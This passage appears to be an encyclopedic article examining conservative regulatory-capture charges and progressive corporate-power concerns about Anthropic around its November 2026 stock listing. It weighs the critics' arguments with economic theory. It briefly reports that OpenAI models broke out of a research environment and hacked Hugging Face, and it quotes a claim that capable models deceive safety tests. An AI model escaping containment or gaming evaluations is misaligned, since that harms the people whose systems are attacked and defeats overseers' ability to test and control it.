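# Regulatory-capture and corporate-power criticism of Anthropic around its November 2026 stock market listing

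## Anthropic's stock market listing and the meaning of regulatory capture

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It develops Claude, a family of AI models, and sells access to them through chatbot subscriptions, tools for writing software, and metered use for businesses that build Claude into their own products. Its best models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable of their time. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

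Critics who say Anthropic has too much influence mean different things by it. Conservatives accuse it of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules meant to benefit the public so that they benefit itself instead. Writers on the left are more worried about corporate power, a firm's ability to set terms for workers, savers, customers or governments that have few alternatives. Some AI safety advocates say Anthropic weakens the laws it claims to want.

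### The listing

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for its listing, Michigan Public reported in *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to potential investors, became public on 26 October. The company then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion and beating the record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a separate sale to selected investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the public offering for individual investors, Revell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, so they could have bought as much as $16 billion of it directly.

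Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November under the ticker ANT. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Investors who got shares at the offer price were up 17% on the day, while anyone who bought at the open was down 13%. Some of the retreat probably had little to do with Anthropic, because the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported US indexes at seven-month lows. Five days later, the columnist Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, still described the shares as down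 from their opening-day high.

Published valuations of Anthropic differ widely. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the opening price, which implies about 18 billion shares. That many shares would be worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 each, the figure Wilcox gives, and about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close. Yet Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gives a market value of "over $1.3 trillion" at nearly the same closing price. The most likely reason is that the sources count shares differently, since some totals include stock options and other shares that a company has promised but not yet issued. On the larger count, the public offering amounted to a little over 5% of the company.

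The buyers own part of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

### The critics and their dates

The Blaze, which published Wilcox's column, is a conservative American outlet founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The Dossier is a right-wing newsletter hostile to regulation in general. Jordan Schachtel, who writes it, is a Washington journalist who has also written for the Federalist, according to the Improve the News Foundation's profile *Jordan Schachtel*. The Roosevelt Institute, the nonprofit partner of Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidential library, is a progressive think tank that favours stronger public control of large companies.

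These are the main dates in the criticism:

- 14 October 2025: David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the post, a reply to Anthropic's Jack Clark.
- Early May 2026: Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, called in the New York Times for mandatory safety audits of AI developers. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates their op-ed to 4 May. Schachtel answered within days in The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, pointing out that Buchanan is an outside adviser to Anthropic.
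- 24 July 2026: An op-ed in a conservative paper, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, made a similar charge against Amodei.
- August 2026: Sacks, by now out of the White House, repeated the accusation on the podcast he co-hosts, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 14 September 2026: Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, argued for the Roosevelt Institute, which she heads, that danger from AI is no reason to let the industry regulate itself.
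- 28 October 2026: Two days after the prospectus came out, JJ Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, set it beside the company's political spending.
- 2 November 2026: Matt Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, asked the US securities regulator to stop the sale, citing nearly $900 billion in spending commitments.
- 9 November 2026: The Roosevelt Institute published its first panel on the listing, *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for the Economy* (2026).
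- 19 November 2026: Senator Elizabeth Warren and others warned of risks to the financial system, in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026). Trading began that day.
- 24 November 2026: The Blaze ran Wilcox's column.
- 3 December 2026: A second panel followed, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026), with Scherer as one of its three experts.

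The Roosevelt Institute's first piece came ten days before trading began, when the panel was discussing an expected sale. Wilcox's column in The Blaze came five days after trading began. The accusation of regulatory capture is older than both. Sacks made it thirteen months before the listing, and when Schachtel took it up, an IPO was only something the company "could very well" do. The listing therefore can't be the source of the accusation, although it did put a market price on the company.

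### Why a company might want to be regulated

A company may want regulation, even though rules cost money to obey, because regulation can also benefit it. George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize, gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and gets it designed for its own benefit. The usual view had been that governments regulate to protect the public, and that regulation helps the industry only when something has gone wrong. Stigler listed four things an industry can want from the state: direct subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices.

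The public loses but seldom resists, because the cost is divided among so many people. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and transfers the $200 million to five firms. Each firm will hire a lobbyist to protect its $40 million, but no household will hire one over $2. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

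He also thought that regulation has drawbacks for the industry that seeks it. Small firms have more influence over legislators than they have in the market, so a dominant company gives up some control when it asks the government to regulate. Anthropic, like any big firm that asks for rules, therefore can't be sure of getting the ones it would have written.

Stigler's theory is mostly about industries acting together, whereas Anthropic's critics accuse one firm of seeking an edge over others. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, is more useful for understanding that accusation. It argues that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then produce less or charge more, the market price goes up, and the firm collects the higher price on everything it sells.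 Unlike a company that cuts prices to drive out a competitor, the firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit while the competitor stays in business.

In a hypothetical market, a large firm sells 100 million subscriptions a year at $100 each. A small firm sells 1 million at the same price, and each subscription costs the small firm $96 to provide. A new law then requires every seller, whatever its size, to pay for a safety audit costing $5 million a year.

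| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions a year | 100 million | 1 million |
| Cost of the audit | $5 million | $5 million |
| Audit cost per subscription | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| Small firm's profit per subscription at $100 | | $4 before, a $1 loss after |
| Extra revenue if the price rises to $101 | $100 million | $1 million |

To break even, the small firm has to charge $101. If the market price rises to that level and the large firm keeps its customers, the large firm takes in an extra $100 million and pays $5 million for the audit, so the rule leaves it $95 million better off even though it also has to comply. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per subscription, and here the price rises by $1 while the audit costs it five cents per subscription.

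The result reverses if the law exempts firms with less than, say, $500 million in sales. The small firm then pays nothing and has no reason to raise its price, while the large firm still pays $5 million. A fixed cost favours big companies only if the law makes small ones pay it too.

Schachtel makes almost exactly the fixed-cost argument. He writes that audits "impose fixed compliance costs that scale beautifully for incumbents and crush everyone else", and his example is a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin. But he says that OpenAI and Google could absorb the costs as easily as Anthropic. If so, the audits would protect leading companies from newcomers, which is closer to Stigler's picture, but would not help Anthropic against its two largest rivals. AI Law Wiki also describes the proposal as audits for frontier models, which a team of seven may well not be building.

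### Sincere and self-interested support

Sacks's phrase implies that the fear is a tactic. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked on regulation inside the federal government, described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. His example was laws that ban liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they closed the legal shops for one day a week. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had money to support the laws.

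The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would gain from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to classify because it could be both. Its staff may believe every warning they publish, and the company may still profit from the laws that follow.

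Yandle's story leaves open whether the Sunday law was a good one. A bootlegger's support for a law is a reason to read the text closely, particularly any clause that the Baptists had no reason to ask for, but it isn't a reason to conclude that drinking is harmless. Sincere support doesn't make a bad rule good either, so knowing whether Amodei means what he says is of limited help in judging whether Anthropic has captured anything.

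### What has to be shown

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that people diagnosed capture far too readily, often on little more evidence than that an industry liked a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a volume they edited, they define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. To establish capture, on their account, an accuser has to do three things:

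1. Set out a model of the public interest, one that others can challenge, against which to judge the rule.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

Whether mandatory audits amount to regulatory capture depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is, a question that accusers tend to skip. Schachtel calls the threats from AI "entirely hypothetical". If he is right, the audits impose costs without any benefit, and a company that promotes them is asking the public to pay to protect its business. If Ball and Buchanan are right about the dangers, a law that serves the public would include audits, and a company that helps to pass one has moved policy in the right direction, even if it profits.

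The second step requires a policy that has actually changed. When Schachtel wrote, the audits were still a proposal in a newspaper. The Washington Examiner's op-ed also makes a prediction, that heavier regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. Such predictions can be reasonable, and people should be free to object before a bill becomes law, but a prediction is a weaker claim than Sacks's claim that a strategy is already under way. On the third step, Sacks went further than most, calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy". Supporting that would require evidence that the states acted because of Anthropic, since legislators also had their own reasons and other people urging them to act.

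Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by how much harm it does. When capture is weak, the rule still does more good than having no rule, so it makes sense to repair it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. Critics who want Congress to stay out of AI altogether need to show that capture would be strong, but they rarely argue for this separately.

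The same book describes an opposite form of capture, which Carpenter calls corrosive, in which the industry weakens a rule instead of using it as a barrier. The safety advocates' complaint is of this kind. Lansing contrasts Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its endorsement of the later SB 53, which she considers far weaker. The conservative charge requires evidence that a rule is heavier than the public interest calls for, while the safety advocates' charge requires evidence that it is too light. Both could be true of Anthropic across different laws, but hardly of the same clause.

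People who study AI policy seem to worry more about capture that leaves regulation too light. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. The experts' main concerns were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers attend to, making it the most frequently cited channel. These are the experts' opinions about where the danger lies, and they don't measure what any company has achieved. Agenda-setting is a fair description of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing with its warnings, so some researchers share his concern about the method, though they mostly fear a different result.

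### Capture and corporate power

Regulatory capture is a claim about rules, while corporate power is a claim about dependence, and either can exist without the other. The barbers of a small town can capture their licensing board and keep out competitors without having any hold over the town's savings. If Congress and the states repealed every AI law, Anthropic would have no rules left to capture, though the repeal itself might be a result of capture. People whose jobs or pensions depend on how a few AI companies fare would still be just as exposed as before.

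The Roosevelt Institute's subject is that exposure. Introducing the first panel, Wilkins wrote that the listing reflected the "immense power and massive share of the economy" of "AI megacompanies", and asked whether workers could benefit. Testing that claim would involve looking at who owns the companies, how much of people's retirement money is in them, and what alternatives customers and employees have. Wilkins refers to several companies, and the case for dependence is stronger for the leading companies together than for Anthropic alone, because a business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can go to OpenAI or Google.

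The two complaints also lead to different remedies. Schachtel wants open competition with no federal audits, while Wilkins wants democratic oversight of AI development that includes workers and civil society. In September, Wilkins interpreted the industry's warnings about AI as a request for more room to regulate itself. Schachtel interprets similar warnings as a request for government to regulate everyone else. A new federal regulator would begin to address Wilkins's complaint, but it is the outcome Schachtel feared from the start.

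The two can reinforce each other. Officials have reason to listen to a company whose collapse would hurt millions of savers, and a rule that shuts out competitors leaves customers with fewer alternatives. Wilcox connects them when he writes that Anthropic did not reach its valuation "simply by out-innovating its rivals" and points to the federal restrictions it has sought. To support that claim, he would have to show that investors paid extra for a regulatory advantage. In its prospectus, Anthropic instead warned investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. That isn't strong evidence against him, because companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

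## The conservative charge that Anthropic uses fear to shape the rules

### Five claims in The Blaze

Wilcox's doubt about how Anthropic earned its valuation is one of five claims he makes at the start of his column. He also says that Anthropic has run a years-long campaign to influence AI regulation, amplifies fears about the technology, has pushed federal restrictions that "could disadvantage competitors", and has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In that opening he gives a source only for the last claim, a link to Anthropic's own statement of its position on open-weight models.

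Anthropic campaigns for AI regulation in public. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) reported that Amodei told the television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he favoured "responsible and thoughtful regulation". The libertarian magazine's headline added that this was the kind Anthropic could afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he published an essay and a proposed framework under which the government could legally block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Anthropic is obviously trying to influence legislation by publishing such proposals, and critics dispute its purpose in doing so.

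Amodei has also used fearful language, writing in the June essay that the most powerful systems may come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" than like cars and aircraft. But "amplify" implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, and Wilcox would need some estimate of how great the danger is to show that.

The claim about federal restrictions is mostly speculative, as the word "could" shows. A government with the power to block deployments could block Anthropic's too, so the restrictions would help Anthropic only if they hurt its competitors more.

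Better evidence for the open-weight claim came in July, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Declining to sign is a weaker step than asking for restrictions, and Amodei has since said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. Still, Anthropic's lone refusal makes "cast suspicion" a fair description of its stance.

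The valuation claim has the least support. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn also noted that AI companies still faced very little federal regulation, so Anthropic's sales grew before it had the federal rules it was asking for. Investors might have paid extra because they expected such rules, but it would be hard to separate that from a bet on the coding tools.

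### The Dossier's case against audits

Schachtel's article in The Dossier is narrower and offers more evidence. He criticizes a single sentence in Ball and Buchanan's op-ed, in which they ask Congress to mandate audits of "A.I. developers' safety claims and processes" by independent expert bodies under government oversight. Besides the compliance-cost argument, he makes arguments about who wrote the proposal, who would carry out the audits, and whose standards would apply.

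He points out that the op-ed disclosed Buchanan's advisory role, and that its main example of danger was Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Both facts are good reasons to want a second source for the threat. Schachtel goes much further and calls the op-ed, in effect, a corporate memo from Anthropic. His only evidence of Ball's part in this is that Ball's rhetoric resembles the company's and that Ball's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, has defended Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. This is weak evidence, because people who agree with a company often sound like it.

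In May 2026, Schachtel could reasonably call the dangers hypothetical, at least as far as his readers could check. In July, models from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks, as Kahn reported. The incident was much less serious than a failed power grid, but it provided evidence of the cyber risk that didn't depend on Anthropic's word.

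His question about staffing is harder to answer. He argues that nearly everyone qualified to audit a frontier model works for the companies the audits would cover or for universities and think tanks those companies fund. He expects a revolving door like the one he sees in drug regulation. He names no auditor and no case, but the worry is reasonable without one because AI is a small field with very high salaries. Regulators of other industries limit the problem by barring examiners from owning shares in the firms they examine and by making them wait before joining one, but such rules can't produce experts who have never depended on the industry.

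Schachtel also predicts that the audits would turn Anthropic's existing practices into the federal standard, forcing every competitor to adopt them or leave the American market. The sentence he quotes doesn't require this. Auditors would check developers' safety claims and processes, which could mean testing each company against its own promises. Congress might well write one standard for every company, and Anthropic would then have an interest in drafting it.

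If that happened, Anthropic could gain even over companies of its own size. Suppose it already spends $200 million a year on safety testing by choice, a large rival spends $50 million, and a new law requires both to spend $200 million. Anthropic's costs would stay the same, while the rival would have to spend another $150 million. Schachtel's fixed-cost argument doesn't account for this advantage. The difficulty for his case is that a company with no interest in capture would want the same law, because it would end the disadvantage of spending money on safety that its rivals save.

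### How David Sacks's accusation changed

These writers take the phrase from Sacks, who used it in October 2025 in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that Clark had written he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and described the White House's frustration with the company as already months old. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, the kind of investor who tends to do better under light rules.

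The October accusation was about state laws and the harm they did to start-ups, but by March 2026 Sacks had turned to federal regulation. He had left his post as AI adviser to co-chair the White House's council of science and technology advisers, and he said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models. Under this regime, companies would need government permission to release a new model or to sell GPUs, the processors that train and run AI, anywhere in the world. He called this "excessively heavy-handed", though he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological and have little to do with shutting out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026).

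That concession weakens his charge more than he seems to have noticed. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires an industry that means to bend policy toward its own interest. If Anthropic wants licensing because its leaders are frightened, the licensing may still be a terrible idea and may still make them richer, but it isn't a "regulatory capture strategy". Sacks nevertheless returned to the phrase on 11 June, the day after Amodei's essay came out. He reposted his October accusation and told readers to "look how many people are saying it", but the accusation's popularity isn't evidence that Anthropic caused any law. Newcomer and Dotan (2026), in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, agreed that the view was increasingly popular in Silicon Valley but rejected it.

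The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker told the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's story is second-hand and he didn't name his sources, so it deserves little weight, although Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't denied it himself.

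Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that Amodei replied on X on 15 August and endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state agency that tests every driver and issues licences. The comparison is slightly off because a DMV is part of the government, while FINRA is much closer to an industry supervising itself. Schachtel's fear of a regulator funded and staffed by the companies it regulates therefore fits a FINRA for AI better than Sacks's fear of bureaucrats does.

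Kahn reported three objections from Sacks to any such agency. The first is delay, because models would have to wait for testing and approval. It is unclear which companies this would hurt most. A start-up with six months of cash might not survive a wait that a trillion-dollar company could. But a delay would also shorten the lead of whichever company has the newest model, and in 2026 that has often been Anthropic.

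Sacks's second objection is that China would not adopt the same constraints and would gain on the United States. Kahn answered that China's laws on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This answers only part of the objection, since a labelling rule doesn't delay the release of a model.

The last objection is the strongest. In a post that Kahn quoted, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". This objection doesn't depend on Anthropic being greedy or mistaken about the danger. An agency that decides who may release a powerful model gives the government, and the few companies it approves, control over who can use one. The more dangerous the technology is, the more valuable that control becomes. But part of what Sacks fears has already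 happened without a new agency, since the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June.

Kahn defended regulation more broadly by pointing out that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He admitted that big chains find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where training a model costs far more than opening a restaurant and there are already only a few leading firms.

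### Open models and the oligopoly

In a July op-ed for the Washington Examiner, Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, gave the fullest account of how the rules would help Anthropic. He compared Anthropic to a maker of patented drugs that gets to design the approval process for generics and makes it so costly that none reach the market. In this comparison, the generics are open-weight models. If they disappeared, businesses that run them on their own machines would have to rent a model from a company such as Anthropic.

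Miller describes three "pillars" in Amodei's proposals: restrictions on open models, mandatory compliance frameworks, and controls on chip exports. For the first, he cites Amodei's Senate testimony that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path" and the June proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Those tests would apply to all frontier models, not only open ones. Miller links them to restrictions on open models by saying that only companies with Anthropic's money could afford the testing. His argument depends on the cost of a test, but he gives no figure for it.

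A better reason than fees to think that open models would fare worse is that developers can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a fault that a regulator finds, or switch the model off. A cautious regulator would therefore probably demand more from open developers before release, even under a neutrally worded law.

The second argument repeats Schachtel's point about compliance, with a ten-person start-up in place of seven engineers. The third is hard to reconcile with the other two. Miller says chip export controls backfired because China invested billions of dollars in its own chip industry after 2022 and became a stronger competitor. If he is right, the controls are bad policy, but they are also poor evidence of regulatory capture by Anthropic, because they strengthen its Chinese rivals.

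None of this explains why Anthropic would need protection when it is already winning. In the Washington Examiner, Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic can keep up its extraordinary revenue growth, it "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly", meaning a market that a few sellers dominate.

At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If they eventually want a share price of 25 times annual profit, which is generous for a mature company, Anthropic would have to earn about $60 billion a year. If it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it needs $200 billion in revenue, about three times its pace in August. If competition pushes prices down until it keeps only 15 cents, it needs $400 billion, about six times that pace. Shareholders can therefore get their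 money's worth through enormous growth or healthy margins, and margins matter more if growth slows.

The oligopoly was real at the end of 2025. Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion that businesses spent on large language models, OpenAI had 27% and Google had 21%, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three deserves some caution, but the combined share of 88% matters more to Doescher's argument. Brookings also quotes the head of the software company Intuit, who calls such models "commodities". Sellers of commodities usually have to compete on price, which would hurt investors who paid for high margins.

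Even so, having a motive does not show that Anthropic acted on it. The three companies reached 88% with hardly any federal regulation, mostly because the computing power for a frontier model costs so much, so the oligopoly may not need regulation to last. OpenAI and Google also share Anthropic's motive. If restrictions on open-weight models protected the leading companies, none of the three should have signed Huang's letter, but Anthropic was the only frontier lab that didn't. Perhaps the others wanted to please the White House or Nvidia. But their behaviour suggests that belonging to the oligopoly isn't enough to make a company ask for rules, and that Anthropic's position comes from something particular to it, whether conviction or calculation.

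### Selling shares in a dangerous product

Some conservatives were more puzzled by the warnings than suspicious of them. In September 2026, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* asked why a company months away from a huge share sale would tell a television audience that its product might wipe out humanity. It compared the warning to Taco Bell advertising a burrito by describing its effects on the intestines, and said the approach looked like self-sabotage.

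Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, put a similar question to Amodei in a letter on 5 October. He said he could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He also cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, and according to Moreno he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

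Moreno's quotations are specific and easy to check, which makes his letter better documented than most of the criticism. His financial figures are less reliable because he seems to have used an old revenue number. He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That multiple implies revenue of roughly $48 billion a year, close to the $47 billion pace Bloomberg had reported for May. At the $65 billion pace from August, the multiple would have been about 31, which is still very high.

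The contradiction Moreno sees is also weaker than it looks, because securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks before it takes their money. An executive who believed that AI might kill people and kept quiet until after the share sale would have behaved much worse. Moreno could fairly ask whether a company with those beliefs should be building the product, but his complaint was mainly about tone. He wrote that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc" on public discussion of the technology, when Amodei could be explaining how it can defend Americans against the threats he describes.

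Sacks treats the warnings as a clever way to make money, while Moreno and the Daily Wire see them as bad for business. The two views can't both be entirely right, but Newcomer and Dotan describe a version of the cynical view that might reconcile them, in which talk of dangerous power is advertising because every company wants a model strong enough to frighten people. On that view, the warnings might put off ordinary investors while attracting corporate customers. Anthropic's revenue pace rose by $18 billion between May and August, while the warnings continued undiminished, which shows that they didn't scare off large numbers of customers but not that they attracted any.

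If the warnings work as advertising or help Anthropic recruit researchers, as Newcomer and Dotan think they do, then the company profits from them even when Congress does nothing. This makes the capture theory harder to prove, because critics can't cite the commercial benefit as evidence that the company is seeking favourable laws.

### Whether the government could judge safety

On 3 December, in The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), Geoffrey Douglas raised an objection that does not depend on Amodei having a financial interest. He was responding to a follow-up essay in which Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, government-mandated testing, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Douglas reads these proposals as allowing regulators to stop a company from developing a model, or from using it internally, if the company had not met the agency's standard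 for models of that power. Regulators would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger.

He then argues against the plan by citing Amodei, who wrote in September that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers "still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. Amodei compares his proposals to the regulation of aircraft and medicines, but regulators in those fields have studied crashes and side effects for decades. Douglas thinks a government agency would understand AI no better than the people who build it.

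This is a serious problem for any law that makes permission depend on passing a test. If a dangerous model can pass, the test gives false assurance, and if the regulator responds by distrusting every result, it may never approve anything. But the developers lack the same knowledge, and they also have a financial stake in the answer. Douglas asks why Amodei thinks the government will judge better than the builders. The government might only need to judge about as well as they do, since it has less reason to hope for a particular result. His argument is a reason against confident licensing by anyone, and it could support going slower as easily as leaving the companies alone.

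### The argument in numbered form

The critics differ on motives and even on whether the warnings help Anthropic, but most of what they say fits into one argument:

1. Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and on that basis asks for binding federal rules. This premise is a matter of record.
2. The warnings make officials more likely to adopt the rules. This needs evidence. When Amodei published his proposals in June, Axios described them as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.
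3. The rules would raise the costs of start-ups, open-weight developers or large rivals by more than they raise Anthropic's. This needs evidence from the text of actual bills. Anthropic's June proposal covered only models above a certain size from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Newcomer and Dotan, so it would have exempted both Schachtel's seven engineers and Miller's ten-person start-up.
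4. With weaker competition, Anthropic could keep its prices or its market share higher than it otherwise would. This is plausible in so concentrated a market, but it still needs evidence, because the companies that remained would go on competing with one another.
5. The public would lose more from the weaker competition than it would gain in safety. This needs evidence too, and the critics mostly assume it.
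6. Congress should therefore refuse the rules, however alarming the warnings are.

The list of premises leaves out Anthropic's motive, and the argument is better without it. If premises 2 to 5 are true, Congress has good reason to refuse even if every warning is sincere. Critics who allege "capture" must also claim that Anthropic seeks the rules to gain the advantage, and Sacks himself wavered on that point.

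Premise 3 is the weakest as critics usually state it, because the victims they most often cite are tiny firms that the proposal doesn't cover. Their case would be stronger if they cited large open-weight developers and challengers just above the thresholds, who would pay for compliance without having Anthropic's revenue. Premise 5 depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the main disagreement.

### What these critics want

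These critics mostly want Washington to limit its control over AI. Sacks wants no approval agency and no permission requirement for models or chips, so that powerful AI spreads widely. Schachtel wants Congress not to mandate audits, leaving developers free to "build, fail, iterate, and try again". Douglas objects to giving the government power to halt a company's research. Miller takes a milder position, accepting that AI needs a discussion of public policy. He wants that discussion to include many more voices than Amodei's, and conditions in which small developers can grow. In a letter, Moreno calls for Amodei to say more in public about national security and less about extinction.

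If Congress did as they ask, it would avoid adding a legal barrier to the existing ones, which would help if the new barrier would have been high. But it would not make computing power cheaper, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have the same hold on the business market that Doescher thinks Anthropic is desperate to keep.

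## The Roosevelt Institute's concerns about ownership, accountability and jobs

The Roosevelt Institute worries most about the market power that the conservative critics would leave alone. Shortly before the midterm elections, it asked four policy experts which single change would most improve Anthropic's accountability and spread the gains from its growth. It suggested that they consider Anthropic's structure, its duties as a public benefit corporation, and public ownership of its shares, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed in June.

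### Four experts with different concerns

Of the four experts, Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre. Andrea Dehlendorf co-leads the group Democracy Takes Work and earlier helped run United for Respect, a retail workers' organisation. Molly Kinder heads the Breakwater Initiative and used to study AI policy at the Brookings Institution. Brian McGrail is senior counsel at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, a vetoed California AI bill.

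Ramzanali's own research is mainly about the businesses that buy AI. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* summarises a report in which he and Akhil Rajan point out that start-ups depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and sells a coding tool of its own. It could give its own product earlier access to a new model, or raise the price competitors pay. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule like the one for broadband, which restricts internet providers from favouring some traffic.

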